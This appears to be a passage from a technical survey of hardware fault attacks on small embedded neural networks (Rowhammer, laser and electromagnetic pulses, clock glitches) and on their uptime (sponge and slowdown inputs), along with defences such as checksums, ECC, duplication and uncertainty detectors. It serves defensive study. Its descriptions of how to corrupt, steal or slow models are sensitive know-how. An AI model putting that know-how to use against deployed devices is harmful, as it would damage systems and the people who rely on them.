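| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 (person detector) | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Four language models | 56.5–63.3% | 25.0% | 25% |

The attacker's program must run on the same machine as the model, and it can make the model useless but can't choose a particular wrong answer. On the image and sound networks, stray bit flips crashed the model's program in fewer than 3% of runs. Abumandour and colleagues didn't attack a phone or single-board computer. Others have used Rowhammer on mobile devices, so the attack is plausible on an edge board that runs apps from several sources. However, the desktop success rates may not hold there.

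### Lasers and pulses on microcontrollers

Rowhammer works because DRAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny, leaky capacitor. Microcontrollers usually run from flash, which traps charge behind an insulator, and SRAM, which holds each bit in a small powered circuit, so rapid reads of nearby rows don't drain them in the same way. Most microcontrollers also run a single firmware image, so there is no separate program to do the hammering. An attacker normally needs physical access to the board and equipment that disturbs the chip directly.

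A laser is the most precise tool for changing individual bits. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes tests with near-infrared laser spots on a 32-bit microcontroller with 128 KB of flash. The laser changed bits as the processor read them but left the stored copy correct. As the spot moved along one axis of the flash, it affected one bit of the fetched data after another.

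These were bit-set faults, which turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. Small positive integers start with zeros and small negative ones start with ones, so the laser can turn 5 into −123 but can't change the top bit of −5. Biases should follow the same pattern, so a fault in a high bit would ruin a small positive bias but leave a small negative one unchanged.

*Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, Hector and colleagues, 2023) used this method on a Cortex-M3. According to a review in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection in Embedded* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026), the attack caused misclassifications by changing several weights during loading, and targeting the most important bits had a greater effect with fewer faults. The targeted instruction loads a single signed byte, so the experiment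 affected int8 weights but not 32-bit biases.

A 2024 study by Hector and colleagues used the same kind of fault to steal weights. *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools*, from the French research organisation CEA, explains that the attacker compares the model's decisions with and without a fault. If forcing a bit to 1 never changes a decision, the bit was probably 1 already. Laser attacks require opening the chip's package and using specialised laboratory equipment, which Hommes and colleagues consider a serious limit outside the laboratory.

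An electromagnetic pulse is less precise but works through the chip's package. Breier and colleagues stored four image networks on a memory chip, each in four number formats, and fired pulses at it with a low-cost commercial tool. A single pulse wiped out almost all of the floating-point models' accuracy. The integer models did better overall, and an int8 VGG-11 still classified about 70% of images correctly, close to its normal accuracy.

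The density of faults was similar in all formats. Breier and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to floating-point exponents, which the pulse corrupted so badly that weights became NaN ("not a number"), a value that spreads through later calculations. They also tracked how often bytes took the values 0xFE and 0xFF, which are nearly all ones. These bytes represent −2 and −1 as int8 weights, so a corrupted weight ends up close to zero. A float-32 number whose top two bytes are both 0xFF is NaN.

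The good int8 result may therefore depend partly on this type of fault, which would do more damage to a 32-bit bias. At the scale used above, setting the top byte of a small positive bias to 0xFF lowers the bias by about 839. Small models also have less spare capacity to absorb faults. In work summarised by Breier and colleagues, Goswami and colleagues applied pulses while a small board was loading int8 weights, and lightweight networks lost up to 40% of their accuracy.

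Other attacks make the processor skip an instruction without changing the weights. Gaine and colleagues used a single pulse on a Cortex-M4 to end a convolution loop early. Lee and colleagues used clock glitches on the same type of core to make the network assign every input to its first class. Checks on stored weights can't detect either attack.

### Checksums for groups of weights

*RADAR* (2021) divides the int8 weights into groups, adds up each group and derives a two-bit signature from the sum. The device stores the correct signatures in secure memory and recomputes them during inference.

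Suppose a group holds the weights 5, 20, −7 and 60, which add up to 78, and its signature is the two bits of the sum worth 128 and 256, which are both 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of the 5, that weight becomes −123 and the sum becomes −50. Both signature bits change to 1, so the device detects the attack. It can then set the group's weights to zero, which usually does much less harm than keeping the −123.

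Two flips can cancel out. Turning 5 into −123 and −7 into 121 leaves the sum at 78. RADAR makes such pairs harder for an attacker to choose by masking the weights before adding them and by drawing each group from scattered parts of the layer. Smaller changes can also go unnoticed. If the 5 becomes 37, the sum rises to 110 and the signature stays the same. RADAR's design allows this because attacks that search for the most harmful bits nearly always flip the top one.

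In a simulation of a complete processor, RADAR added less than 1% to inference time. This is consistent with a rough count for ResNet-8, where adding up the 77,000 weights takes about 0.6% as many operations as the 12.5 million multiplications for one image. With 512 weights in a group, the signatures would take only 38 bytes. The method suits convolutional networks because they use each weight many times per image. A fully connected network uses each weight once, so the check would need about one addition for every multiplication, as it would for each token a language model generates.

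RADAR doesn't help against CoarseHammer, because it protects only the int8 weights. Abumandour and colleagues found this gap in most defences for model parameters. One such defence, which reconstructs damaged weights, excludes biases on the grounds that they are too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely, but an attacker willing to flip any bit doesn't need that precision.

### Error-correcting codes

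An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data so the hardware can find and correct a flipped bit. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which corrects any single flip in that block and detects any two, but may miss three or more.

The extra bits take 12.5% more memory, or about 26 KB for the 211,000-byte person detector. *Secure and Storage-Efficient Deep Learning Models for Edge AI* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) also gives 12.5%, along with about 10% more time and 20% more hardware, but elsewhere gives the overhead as 18% per bit, so these figures are only rough guides. A developer can't easily add hardware ECC to a finished chip, and decoding every word in software would be slow.

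ECC that covers the whole memory has a clear advantage over RADAR because it protects weights, biases and scales alike. It can also correct a single bit that changes during a flash read, provided the check comes after the point where the fault enters. But researchers have produced Rowhammer flips in DRAM with ECC, so ECC reduces but does not eliminate the risk from a determined attacker.

Some designs avoid the extra memory by hiding the check bits inside the weights. *SANAI* (2026) does this with a secret key, so that an attacker who alters a weight can't simply compute the matching check bits. It protects the most sensitive layers, about a quarter of the model, and stores the check bits in less important weights elsewhere. A ResNet-18 kept 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even when each bit in the protected layers had a 6% chance of flipping, which leaves at least one wrong bit in about 39% of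 8-bit weights.

However, the test excluded errors in the carriers. Real memory faults could hit them too, and an attacker who knew the design could target them. According to Abumandour and colleagues, another in-place scheme leaves the int32 biases unprotected.

### Clipping the outputs

Range restriction assumes that a corrupted weight produces abnormally large values. A defence called Ranger runs the network on a fifth of the training set, records the largest output of each activation layer and clips any later output above that maximum. This works well when a float-32 weight has become 10³⁸.

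Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger to their six int8 networks, and CoarseHammer's success rate didn't change on any of them. Integer inference already clips each layer's output to a range chosen from sample inputs, and Ranger's limits matched that range in 91% of the activation layers. A corrupted bias pushes its channel to one end of the range, which is still within the limits, so Ranger doesn't clip it.

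The researchers also tried tighter limits for every channel of every operation, but the attack still succeeded in 96.8–100% of runs on five networks. On ResNet-50 the success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5%, which is still too high to count as a defence.

### A second network as a check

*DeepDyve* (2020) runs a small checker network beside the main one and compares their answers. The developer tries several checker designs and picks one that balances the faults it catches against the computation it adds. If the two networks disagree, the device runs the main network again. After a brief fault, such as a skipped instruction, the second run will probably be correct.

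Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve with a checker half the size of the main model, then flipped 20 bits in each network. DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, up from 9% in normal operation, but repeating the inference couldn't restore the right answers because the flipped bits were still in memory. The 96% figure also reflects disagreement between two corrupted networks, so it doesn't measure how well an intact checker would detect faults.

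The jump from 9% to 96% would still make a useful alarm. An edge device could respond by reloading the intact model file from storage. However, a half-size checker would add 50% to the memory for weights. If computation grows with model size, the checker and repeated inference on 9% of inputs would together add about 59% to the computation. CoarseHammer affects the results for nearly every input, so running a stored test image now and then might detect it with much less computation and memory. Abumandour and colleagues didn't test this.

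### Duplicating only the 32-bit values

If most of the danger lies in a few small arrays, the obvious response is to keep spare copies of them. Based on the shares that Abumandour and colleagues give, one extra copy would add between 0.2% and 9.7% to parameter memory. The table shows the extra memory for the three MLPerf Tiny networks, calculated rather than measured, by counting one bias per output channel. The DS-CNN figure uses the 22,600-parameter version from the CoarseHammer tests.

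| Network | Biases | One extra copy | Increase in parameter memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 588 | 2.4 KB | 9.7% |
| ResNet-8 | 346 | 1.4 KB | 1.8% |
| MobileNetV1 0.25 | 2,738 | 11.0 KB | 5.0% |

In the four language models, the high-precision arrays hold less than 0.04% of the parameter bits. A copy of these arrays for a model with 3.2 billion 8-bit weights would take less than 1.3 MB.

Comparing the copies should also be quick. At about five processor cycles per value, checking the person detector's 2,738 biases would take about 14,000 cycles. On the 84 MHz NUCLEO-F401RE board, that is 0.16 milliseconds, about 0.1% of the 158 milliseconds that one query takes.

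With two copies, the device can detect a mismatch but can't determine which copy is right. With three, it can take a majority vote on each bit, but this needs twice as much extra memory. The vote fails only if the same bit flips in two copies. ResNet-8's biases contain 11,072 bits, so two random flips in different copies would hit the same bit about once in 11,000 times. A laser could deliberately hit the same bit in two copies, which is a reason to store the copies differently, for example by inverting every bit of one copy. A bit-set fault could then change a bit from 0 to 1 in an uninverted copy, but couldn't make the matching change from 1 to 0 in the inverted one.

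Some software also stores a 32-bit multiplier for each channel, which rescales the accumulator at the end of the layer. A bit flip in a multiplier could also distort the whole channel, and copying the multipliers would roughly double the overhead. The int8 weights would still need a defense like RADAR against an attacker who can choose exactly which bits to flip.

Abumandour and colleagues didn't test duplication, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it on these values. In the nearest experiment, Guillemé and colleagues simulated bit flips in a pruned 8-bit network. Breier and colleagues report that hardware voting on selected parts improved its fault tolerance by about 96% over no protection. This supports selective copying in general, but it doesn't show how well copying only the biases would work.

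### Proving that a flip is harmless

All these tests sample some flips and leave others untried. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, instead try to prove that no permitted flip can change a network's answer. Their tool, BFAVerifier, works in two stages:

1. It takes one parameter, finds the range of values that flips could give it and calculates how far the network's outputs could move. If the correct class always stays ahead, the parameter is safe.
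2. For parameters that the first stage can't clear, it writes the network as a set of equations and inequalities. A solver then either proves that no flip works or finds one that does.

The first stage may overestimate the danger but never misses a harmful flip. The table shows results for 8-bit networks that recognise MNIST digits, with one flipped bit and 20 unaltered images per network.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Parameters | Images proved safe | Images with a harmful flip |
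|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 8,280 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 26,620 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 47,360 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 8,500 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 28,480 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 52,460 | 0 | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks resist bit flips better, but the network in the last row of the table is an exception. The first stage cleared 99.9% of its parameters as safe, yet the solver found a harmful flip for every image.

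The results were worse for small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Zhang and colleagues ran 165 checks of safety properties that the undamaged networks satisfied. In 133 of them, changing up to four bits in a single parameter broke the property. The tool proved that the property would hold in 14 checks and ran out of time after an hour in the other 18. Here too, the first stage cleared at least 98% of the parameters on average. The tool may be useful in practice because it leaves a short list of parameters that a developer could protect with copies or checksums.

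BFAVerifier doesn't cover CoarseHammer, because the tested networks store biases in the same 4 or 8 bits as the weights. Zhang and colleagues say that a different format would only require changing the range of values in the first stage, but they haven't tested 32-bit biases. The proofs also hold only when a single parameter is corrupted. A 52,460-parameter network has about 1.4 billion pairs of parameters, so checking every pair this way is impractical.

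Network size also limits the method. For a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, 54 of 360 checks timed out, even with a data-centre graphics card for the first stage and a 64-core server for the second. The method can in principle handle convolutional networks such as ResNet-8, but its first stage becomes less accurate on them.

### Compression and redundancy

A compressed network has fewer spare weights to make up for a damaged one. Rahaman and colleagues try to use this for security. Their system, WINGs, stores a reduced form of the weights and uses small prediction models to rebuild the rest during inference. It shrank an AlexNet for CIFAR-10 from 136.8 to 7.6 MB. A flipped bit in a prediction model affects many rebuilt weights, and Rahaman and colleagues argue that the sharper loss of accuracy makes tampering easy to notice.

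The only evidence is a comparison of accuracy after a bit-flip attack, which was 62% when the flips hit the prediction models and 67.27% when they hit ordinary compressed weights. The paper gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or procedure for raising an alarm. A device in use has no correct answers to check its outputs against, so it can't measure a drop in accuracy. Even with 100 labelled test images, the margin of error would be about nine points, larger than the five-point difference. The result does show that the compressed model is easier to damage. The better argument for WINGs is that a smaller model needs less memory for error-correcting codes.

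Pruning removes redundancy more directly, but studies have found different effects. Guillemé and colleagues found that heavier pruning made networks more sensitive to bit flips. Dangarikar and Merkel found no clear trend in their adversarially trained MNIST networks. The two researchers set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero, as a stuck memory cell might, and repeated each test five times. The table shows accuracy with 40% of the remaining weights zeroed, and the standard deviation across runs.

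| Weights pruned beforehand | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

Moderate pruning appears to help, but with five runs and a spread of 31 points, the 23-point gap between the first and third rows could easily be chance. With 80% of the remaining weights zeroed, every network's accuracy was close to random guessing. Adversarial training had a more visible effect than pruning, and the gap between adversarially and normally trained networks became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were zero. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that damaged weights push the decision boundary back towards the images, but they didn't test this.

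The two studies probably disagree because they simulated different faults. Setting a weight to zero amounts to more pruning, which a network that has already been pruned and retrained may tolerate fairly well. A bit flip, however, can make a weight large. If the device stores a pruned int8 network in the ordinary format, zeros included, a flip in the top bit turns a deleted weight into −128. Pruning then leaves just as many bits exposed, with fewer useful weights to compensate. Removing whole channels avoids this problem because the deleted weights no longer take up memory.

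## Detecting unreliable predictions and falling back at run time

A model with intact weights can still give wrong answers when its inputs change, for example when a camera lens fogs over, a microphone picks up wind, or someone holds up an object that wasn't in the training data. The device has no correct labels to check against, so it has to estimate from the network's own calculations whether an answer is reliable. This estimate is useful only if the device can do something safer than act on an unreliable answer.

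### The softmax score

A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score z. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these numbers, the softmax score, takes no extra computation, but it is easy to mistake for the probability that the answer is right. Softmax only compares the classes with each other, so a digit classifier given a picture of a shoe still divides 100% among the ten digits. Raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the first class 99.7%, whether the picture shows a clear digit or a shoe with a similar outline.

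*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) uses AUROC to measure how well the softmax score separates correct predictions from inputs that a device should reject. AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random input from the other group, so guessing gives 0.5. For a small network trained on MNIST digits, AUROC was 0.07 when the other group was pictures of clothes. The clothes nearly always got higher scores than the digits the network had classified correctly. The softmax score did much better on two other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.90 for a keyword spotter given unknown words and 0.88 for ResNet-8 given house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 photographs. The score can therefore work well, but a developer can't assume that it will on untested kinds of input.

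### Calibration after quantization

A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every raw score by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 3, the raw scores above give the first class a confidence of 81% instead of 99.7%, and the predicted class stays the same. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples.

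Rounding shifts the raw scores, so the developer should choose T using the int8 model's outputs, not the float-32 original's. An 8-bit probability also has steps of about 0.004, so 99.7% and 99.9% may be stored as the same number, and no threshold can then separate them. The gap between the two highest raw scores keeps more detail near 100%. Ghanathe and Wilton don't compare calibration before and after quantization, so their results don't show how large the shift is.

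Good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee reliable warnings on corrupted data. In tests, temperature scaling improved the MNIST network's probabilities on clean digits but made it worse at detecting a loss of accuracy on corrupted ones, with the detection score (AUPRC) falling from 0.54 to 0.47. AUPRC combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of real accuracy drops that trigger an alarm, and a perfect detector scores 1.

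### An ensemble that fits in kilobytes

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. These predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the average confidence, but running two networks takes about twice as long as running one. An early-exit ensemble needs only one network, with extra classifiers attached partway through. Those classifiers work with cruder features, so they need large layers. On ResNet-8, the classifiers added 397,000 parameters.

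QUTE uses the early classifiers only during training and adds about 8,200 parameters to the same network. It attaches several small output heads to the end of the network. Before each batch of training data, the software copies a layer of weights from each early classifier into its matching head, which teaches the heads to use the final features in different ways. After training, the developer deletes the early classifiers and the overconfident original output, and the device averages the outputs of the remaining heads.

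| Board | Task | Plain network | QUTE adds | A second full network adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F767ZI, 216 MHz | Spoken words | 294.5 KB, 22.7 ms | 3.3 KB, 6% latency | 27.1 KB, 100% latency |
| STM32F767ZI, 216 MHz | CIFAR-10 | 344.4 KB, 58.0 ms | 10.9 KB, 3% | 79.0 KB, 100% |
| STM32L432KC, 80 MHz | Spoken words | 84.8 KB, 160.7 ms | 8.2 KB, 8% | 26.5 KB, 100% |
| STM32L432KC, 80 MHz | CIFAR-10 | 187.5 KB, 291.2 ms | 13.5 KB, 2% | does not fit |
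| STM32L432KC, 80 MHz | MNIST | 100.3 KB, 5.0 ms | 7.9 KB, 16% | 9.0 KB, 86% |

QUTE's reported latency is 31% lower on average than that of larger ensembles, but QUTE is always slightly slower than the plain network.

The next table gives AUROC for detecting the network's own mistakes, including those on corrupted inputs, and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

| Task | Mistakes, softmax | Mistakes, QUTE | Unfamiliar, softmax | Unfamiliar, QUTE |
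|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Spoken words | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Most of the benefit is on MNIST. The gain is one to three points on the other two tasks, so a developer should measure the plain softmax score before using memory for a replacement.

QUTE has a clearer advantage in detecting a lasting drop in accuracy, such as from a dirty lens. The device averages its confidence over the last 100 predictions and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. QUTE's AUPRC was 0.63 on corrupted digits and 0.61 on corrupted speech, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for the plain networks. On CIFAR-10, its AUPRC rose from 0.30 for the mildest corruption to 0.78 for the most severe, so light fog would probably cause either missed drops or many false alarms. At one picture a minute, the device also needs an hour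 and 40 minutes to collect 100 predictions.

### Later detectors

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, look inside the network instead of at its output. At two or three layers, a small int8 head predicts the layer's d activations from those of the layer before. It gives each activation a an expected value μ and a normal spread σ, and the surprise score is

S = (1/d) Σ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

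If the head predicts an activation of 0.5 with a spread of 0.1, an activation of 0.6 contributes 1 to the sum and an activation of 0.8 contributes 9. An odd input can therefore raise the score even when the softmax output looks normal. SNAP-UQ scored 0.66 on corrupted digits and 0.65 on corrupted speech. On speech it raised the alarm after a median of 41 frames, compared with 67 for the plain network.

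The published memory and latency figures are hard to believe. On the larger of two microcontrollers, the keyword spotter took 220 KB and 60 ms without the detector but 182 KB and 52 ms with it. Adding heads can't shrink a network, so the two builds must differ in other ways. The size of the heads gives a better estimate of how much memory the detector adds. With 128 activations and a 32-number summary of the previous layer, one head takes about 8.4 KB. At the top of the recommended range, with 512 activations and a 128-number summary, it takes 132 KB, and two such heads would fill the STM32L432KC's flash.

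The comparison with older methods is doubtful too. All 42 AUROC figures for those methods match Ghanathe and Wilton's to two decimal places, although the MNIST network is 99.0% accurate in one paper and about 91% in the other. Lamaakal and colleagues probably compared results from their own network with results from a different one.

*TCUQ* (2025) checks whether the model's behaviour stays consistent over a short series of inputs. This suits a continuous sensor better than a camera that takes one picture an hour.

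### Choosing a fallback

The right response to an uncertain prediction depends on the product:

- The device can abstain and wait for the next input, which suits a camera that takes another picture a second later.
- It can ask a larger model, usually on a server. This takes radio energy and a working connection, and the data leaves the building.
- It can use a simple rule. A thermostat might return to a fixed schedule, for example.
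- It can enter a safe state, as when a robot arm stops or a lock stays shut.

The threshold determines how often the device abstains. To abstain on 5% of inputs, a developer can rank 1,000 test inputs by uncertainty and set the threshold so that only the top 50 exceed it. The rate stays near 5% only while real inputs resemble the test inputs. In fog, most pictures might exceed the threshold, and a strict cap on abstentions would then force the device to act on predictions when they are least reliable. The device should therefore switch to the simple rule or the safe state after a long run of uncertain inputs.

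### Early exit and its worst case

Confidence scores can also save energy. An early-exit network keeps a classifier partway through and stops there if that classifier is confident enough, so easy inputs need less computation. If a fraction p of inputs leaves at time t₁ and the rest finish at t₂, the mean latency is

mean = p·t₁ + (1 − p)·t₂

Suppose 80% of pictures exit early, taking t₁ = 100 ms each, and the rest take t₂ = 300 ms, which is close to ResNet-8's time on the STM32L432KC. The mean time is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 140 ms. If an attacker prevents all early exits (p = 0), every picture takes 300 ms. At the chip's typical 25 mW, a camera that classifies one picture a second would then use 648 joules a day instead of 302. An AA battery of about 10,000 joules would last 15 days instead of 33, even if nothing else drew power.

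A design that allows 150 ms per picture falls another 150 ms behind with each picture that takes 300 ms, and one picture in five takes that long even without an attacker. A real-time design therefore has to allow t₂ for every picture. Early exit can extend battery life, but it can't justify a slower chip or a tighter deadline. QUTE avoids this problem because every input takes the same path, but this also means it saves no energy on easy inputs.

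### Inputs built to keep a network running

*A Panda?* (2020) introduced DeepSloth, the first well-known attack of this kind on early exits. Like an ordinary adversarial attack, it makes small changes to an image, but their purpose is to keep the network from stopping early. When the attacker had access to the weights and perturbed each image separately, the attack removed all the computational savings. A single reusable pattern also slowed networks down, and standard adversarial training didn't prevent the attack.

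The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSloth attacked a network split between an edge device and a server. The attack forced at least 96% of inputs to continue to the server. Mean latency rose from 0.5 ms to about 11 ms on CIFAR-10 (22-fold) and from 7.4 ms to about 11 ms on Tiny ImageNet (1.5-fold). The increase was larger on CIFAR-10 because far more of its images normally exited the network early.

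Sponge examples are inputs designed to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts the original results, which include a roughly 30-fold increase on language models and a translation service that slowed from about 1 ms to several seconds. Gu and colleagues attribute most of this to longer text sequences. On an edge board that generates ten tokens a second, a prompt that lengthens a reply from 100 tokens to the 1,000-token limit would occupy the board for 100 seconds instead of 10.

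Sponge images raise the number of non-zero activations, which cancels the savings on hardware that skips zeros (*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, 2024). The effect on image classifiers is disputed. A later study in Gu and colleagues' survey found an increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results. Ordinary dense code multiplies by zeros anyway, so this attack has little to exploit in a fixed image network on a plain microcontroller.

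### Slowdowns on edge boards

In object tracking, a detector finds objects in each video frame and a tracker matches them to objects from earlier frames, so more objects take longer to track. The SlowTrack attack exploits this by creating phantom objects. In recent measurements on a Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful edge board, it raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 ms, and every frame missed a 50 ms deadline.

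TrackShield (2026) limits how many tracks and detections enter the matching step. The limit alone cut tracking time to 12.6 ms. When the defence also deleted likely phantoms, tracking time fell to 6.3 ms, with 0.7% of deadlines missed and about 1 ms of overhead per frame. In normal use, the tracking score fell by about one point at the cautious setting, but it fell from 57.2 to 14.7 at the most aggressive setting. The defence restores only speed, and the tracker still loses real objects during an attack.

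On the same board, the TrackFlood attack (2026) multiplied total processing time by at most 1.47 at the usual noise limit of 8/255, and no frame missed a 33 ms deadline. With four times as much noise, it multiplied processing time by 13.5, and every frame missed the deadline. Capping the number of detections cut the weaker attack's delay to 1–3%, but on one detector, reaching 1% meant discarding 58% of the detections in clean video. Gu led both studies and the survey, so the evidence comes largely from one group.

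A slowdown in one stage matters in proportion to that stage's usual share of the time. If the share is f and the stage becomes A times slower, the total grows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

If taking and preparing each picture adds 60 ms to the earlier example, the normal mean is 200 ms, and the network accounts for 70% of it. The attack makes the network 2.14 times slower but the whole process only 1.8 times slower, at 360 ms.

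### Time limits and their accuracy cost

To save time, a limit has to apply before the slow step. Many detectors, for example, propose thousands of boxes, remove duplicates and then report at most 300 objects. Limiting the number of proposed boxes speeds up duplicate removal, but lowering the 300-object maximum does not, because it applies afterwards.

In an early-exit network, the device can set a timer and use the most recent exit's answer when time runs out. Ghanathe and Wilton report that simple exits after the first and second of ResNet-8's three stages were 60.2% and 70.7% accurate, compared with 84% for the final output. Stopping every input at the second exit would lower accuracy by about 13 points. In normal use, the timer would affect only the harder inputs, on which the second exit is probably less than 70.7% accurate. During an attack, the early answer also comes from an image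 the attacker has altered, so the device should treat a timeout as an uncertain prediction and use its fallback.

Retraining can restore early exits, but with a large loss of accuracy. Gu and colleagues describe a defence for a 12-layer language network whose average exit had moved to layer 11.5 under attack. Training on altered text brought the average back to between 6.1 and 6.4, but lowered normal accuracy by 8 to 18 points.

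### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a device measures uncertainty can raise or lower its confidence in a prediction. To hide a wrong answer, the attacker can search for an adversarial example that the model misclassifies with high confidence. QUTE's heads share nearly all of one network, so the attacker can target them all with a single gradient. To trigger the fallback, the attacker can lower the confidence.

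| Control | Inputs in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QUTE | natural corruption and unfamiliar data, no attacker | AUROC 0.84–0.91 |
| SNAP-UQ, main results | natural corruption and unfamiliar data | AUROC 0.86–0.94 |
| TrackShield | attacks not adapted to the defence | missed deadlines cut from 100% to 0.7% |
| Twelve input filters before a confidence check | attacks adapted to each filter | at least 99.8% of attacked inputs still went to the server |

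The filter test comes from GateDrain (2026), another study led by Gu, in which edge devices send uncertain inputs to a shared server. The attack roughly doubled demand on the server. When the server was already near capacity, the time within which 99% of ordinary requests finished grew by 2.3 to 12.8 times. During a flood from many fake senders, limiting all unauthenticated requests cut this time from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms. But it also raised the share of legitimate unauthenticated requests that were rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%. Devices whose requests were rejected had to use their own smaller models, and estimated accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

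Attackers can abuse safe states in the same way. In another attack from the survey, short phrases that sounded like safety warnings made robots stop in up to 98.3% of attempts. Stopping is still better than a collision, but the fallback should leave the owner some control. For example, a lock should switch to a keypad so that its owner can still open it. If it simply stays shut, anyone with a printed pattern can lock people out.

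## Fitting several controls on one device

Most researchers add one control to a model and measure the result. A product usually needs several, which compete for memory and time and can undo each other.

### Why defences interfere

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, trace many of these side effects to overfitting and memorisation. An overfitted network does better on its training data than on new data. A network has memorised a record if it would probably misclassify that record without having trained on it. Membership inference exploits both overfitting and memorisation to try to identify training records.

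Adversarial training makes this leak worse, because it gives individual training images more influence on the decision boundary. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that all six robust training methods tested made membership inference easier. Larger networks tend to leak more, so microcontroller models probably leak less. The leak matters for a lock trained on a family's faces, but hardly at all for a detector trained on public photographs.

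One control can also serve two purposes. Differentially private training limits each record's influence by capping its gradient and adding noise, which hinders both membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. Some studies found that it also resists poisoned training data, but Duddu, Szyller and Asokan cite later work that attributes this benefit to training settings.

### Measured conflicts

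A backdoor watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen model. The owner trains the network to give chosen answers to secret images, then tries those images on a suspected copy. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) used 100 traffic signs as the secret images for a CIFAR-10 network, and trained ten networks for each pair of controls.

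*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested 30 more pairs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and UTKFace, a set of faces sorted by age. The watermark was a white square added to the image. The table gives results from both studies.

| Controls | Data | Measure | One control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, with a watermark | CIFAR-10 | adversarial accuracy | 82% | 65% |
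| Watermark, with private training | CIFAR-10 | watermark accuracy | 97% | 12% |
| Watermark, then fine-tuning on clean data | Fashion-MNIST | watermark accuracy | 99.9% | 10.2% |
| Watermark, then pruning | Fashion-MNIST | watermark accuracy | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| Watermark, then pruning | UTKFace | watermark accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, then pruning | Fashion-MNIST | adversarial accuracy | 76.6% | 46.0% |
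| Adversarial training, then pruning | UTKFace | adversarial accuracy | 37.4% | 0% |

The first row is less certain than it looks because Szyller and Asokan give the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy as 88% in one table and 82% in others. If 82% is right, the attack on that network had no effect and was probably too weak to measure its robustness. The watermark survived at 97% while the robustness fell, but Duddu and colleagues reverse the direction of the conflict by describing the same result as adversarial training suppressing the watermark.

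The pruning in these tests removes weights that respond to backdoors, so it attacks the watermark directly and is a harsher test than ordinary pruning, which aims to save memory. In the last two rows, pruning raised the robust UTKFace network's clean accuracy from 73.4% to 80.3% and cut its adversarial accuracy to 0%, exactly matching the undefended network on both. Either pruning erased the adversarial training completely or the test used the wrong model. Dangarikar and Merkel's pruned MNIST networks, by contrast, lost almost no robustness, though they were retrained after pruning.

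Private training conflicts with the watermark because it prevents the network from memorising the few odd images that the watermark relies on. Szyller and Asokan tried exempting those images from the noise, which raised watermark accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 12% to 67%. But private training had already cut that network's clean accuracy from 92% to 38%, so few developers would want the combination.

### Predicting a conflict

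Duddu and colleagues propose that two controls applied at different stages conflict if the earlier one depends on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, a backdoor watermark depends on the network's ability to learn a hidden trigger, so a later backdoor defence should damage it. Two controls applied at the same stage conflict if the later one changes the whole model.

The rule was right for 27 of the 30 pairs. Its three errors were all missed conflicts, so it found only five of the eight conflicts. Tuning the settings removed one of those it missed. A developer can therefore use the rule to exclude bad combinations quickly, but still has to test the combinations it allows.

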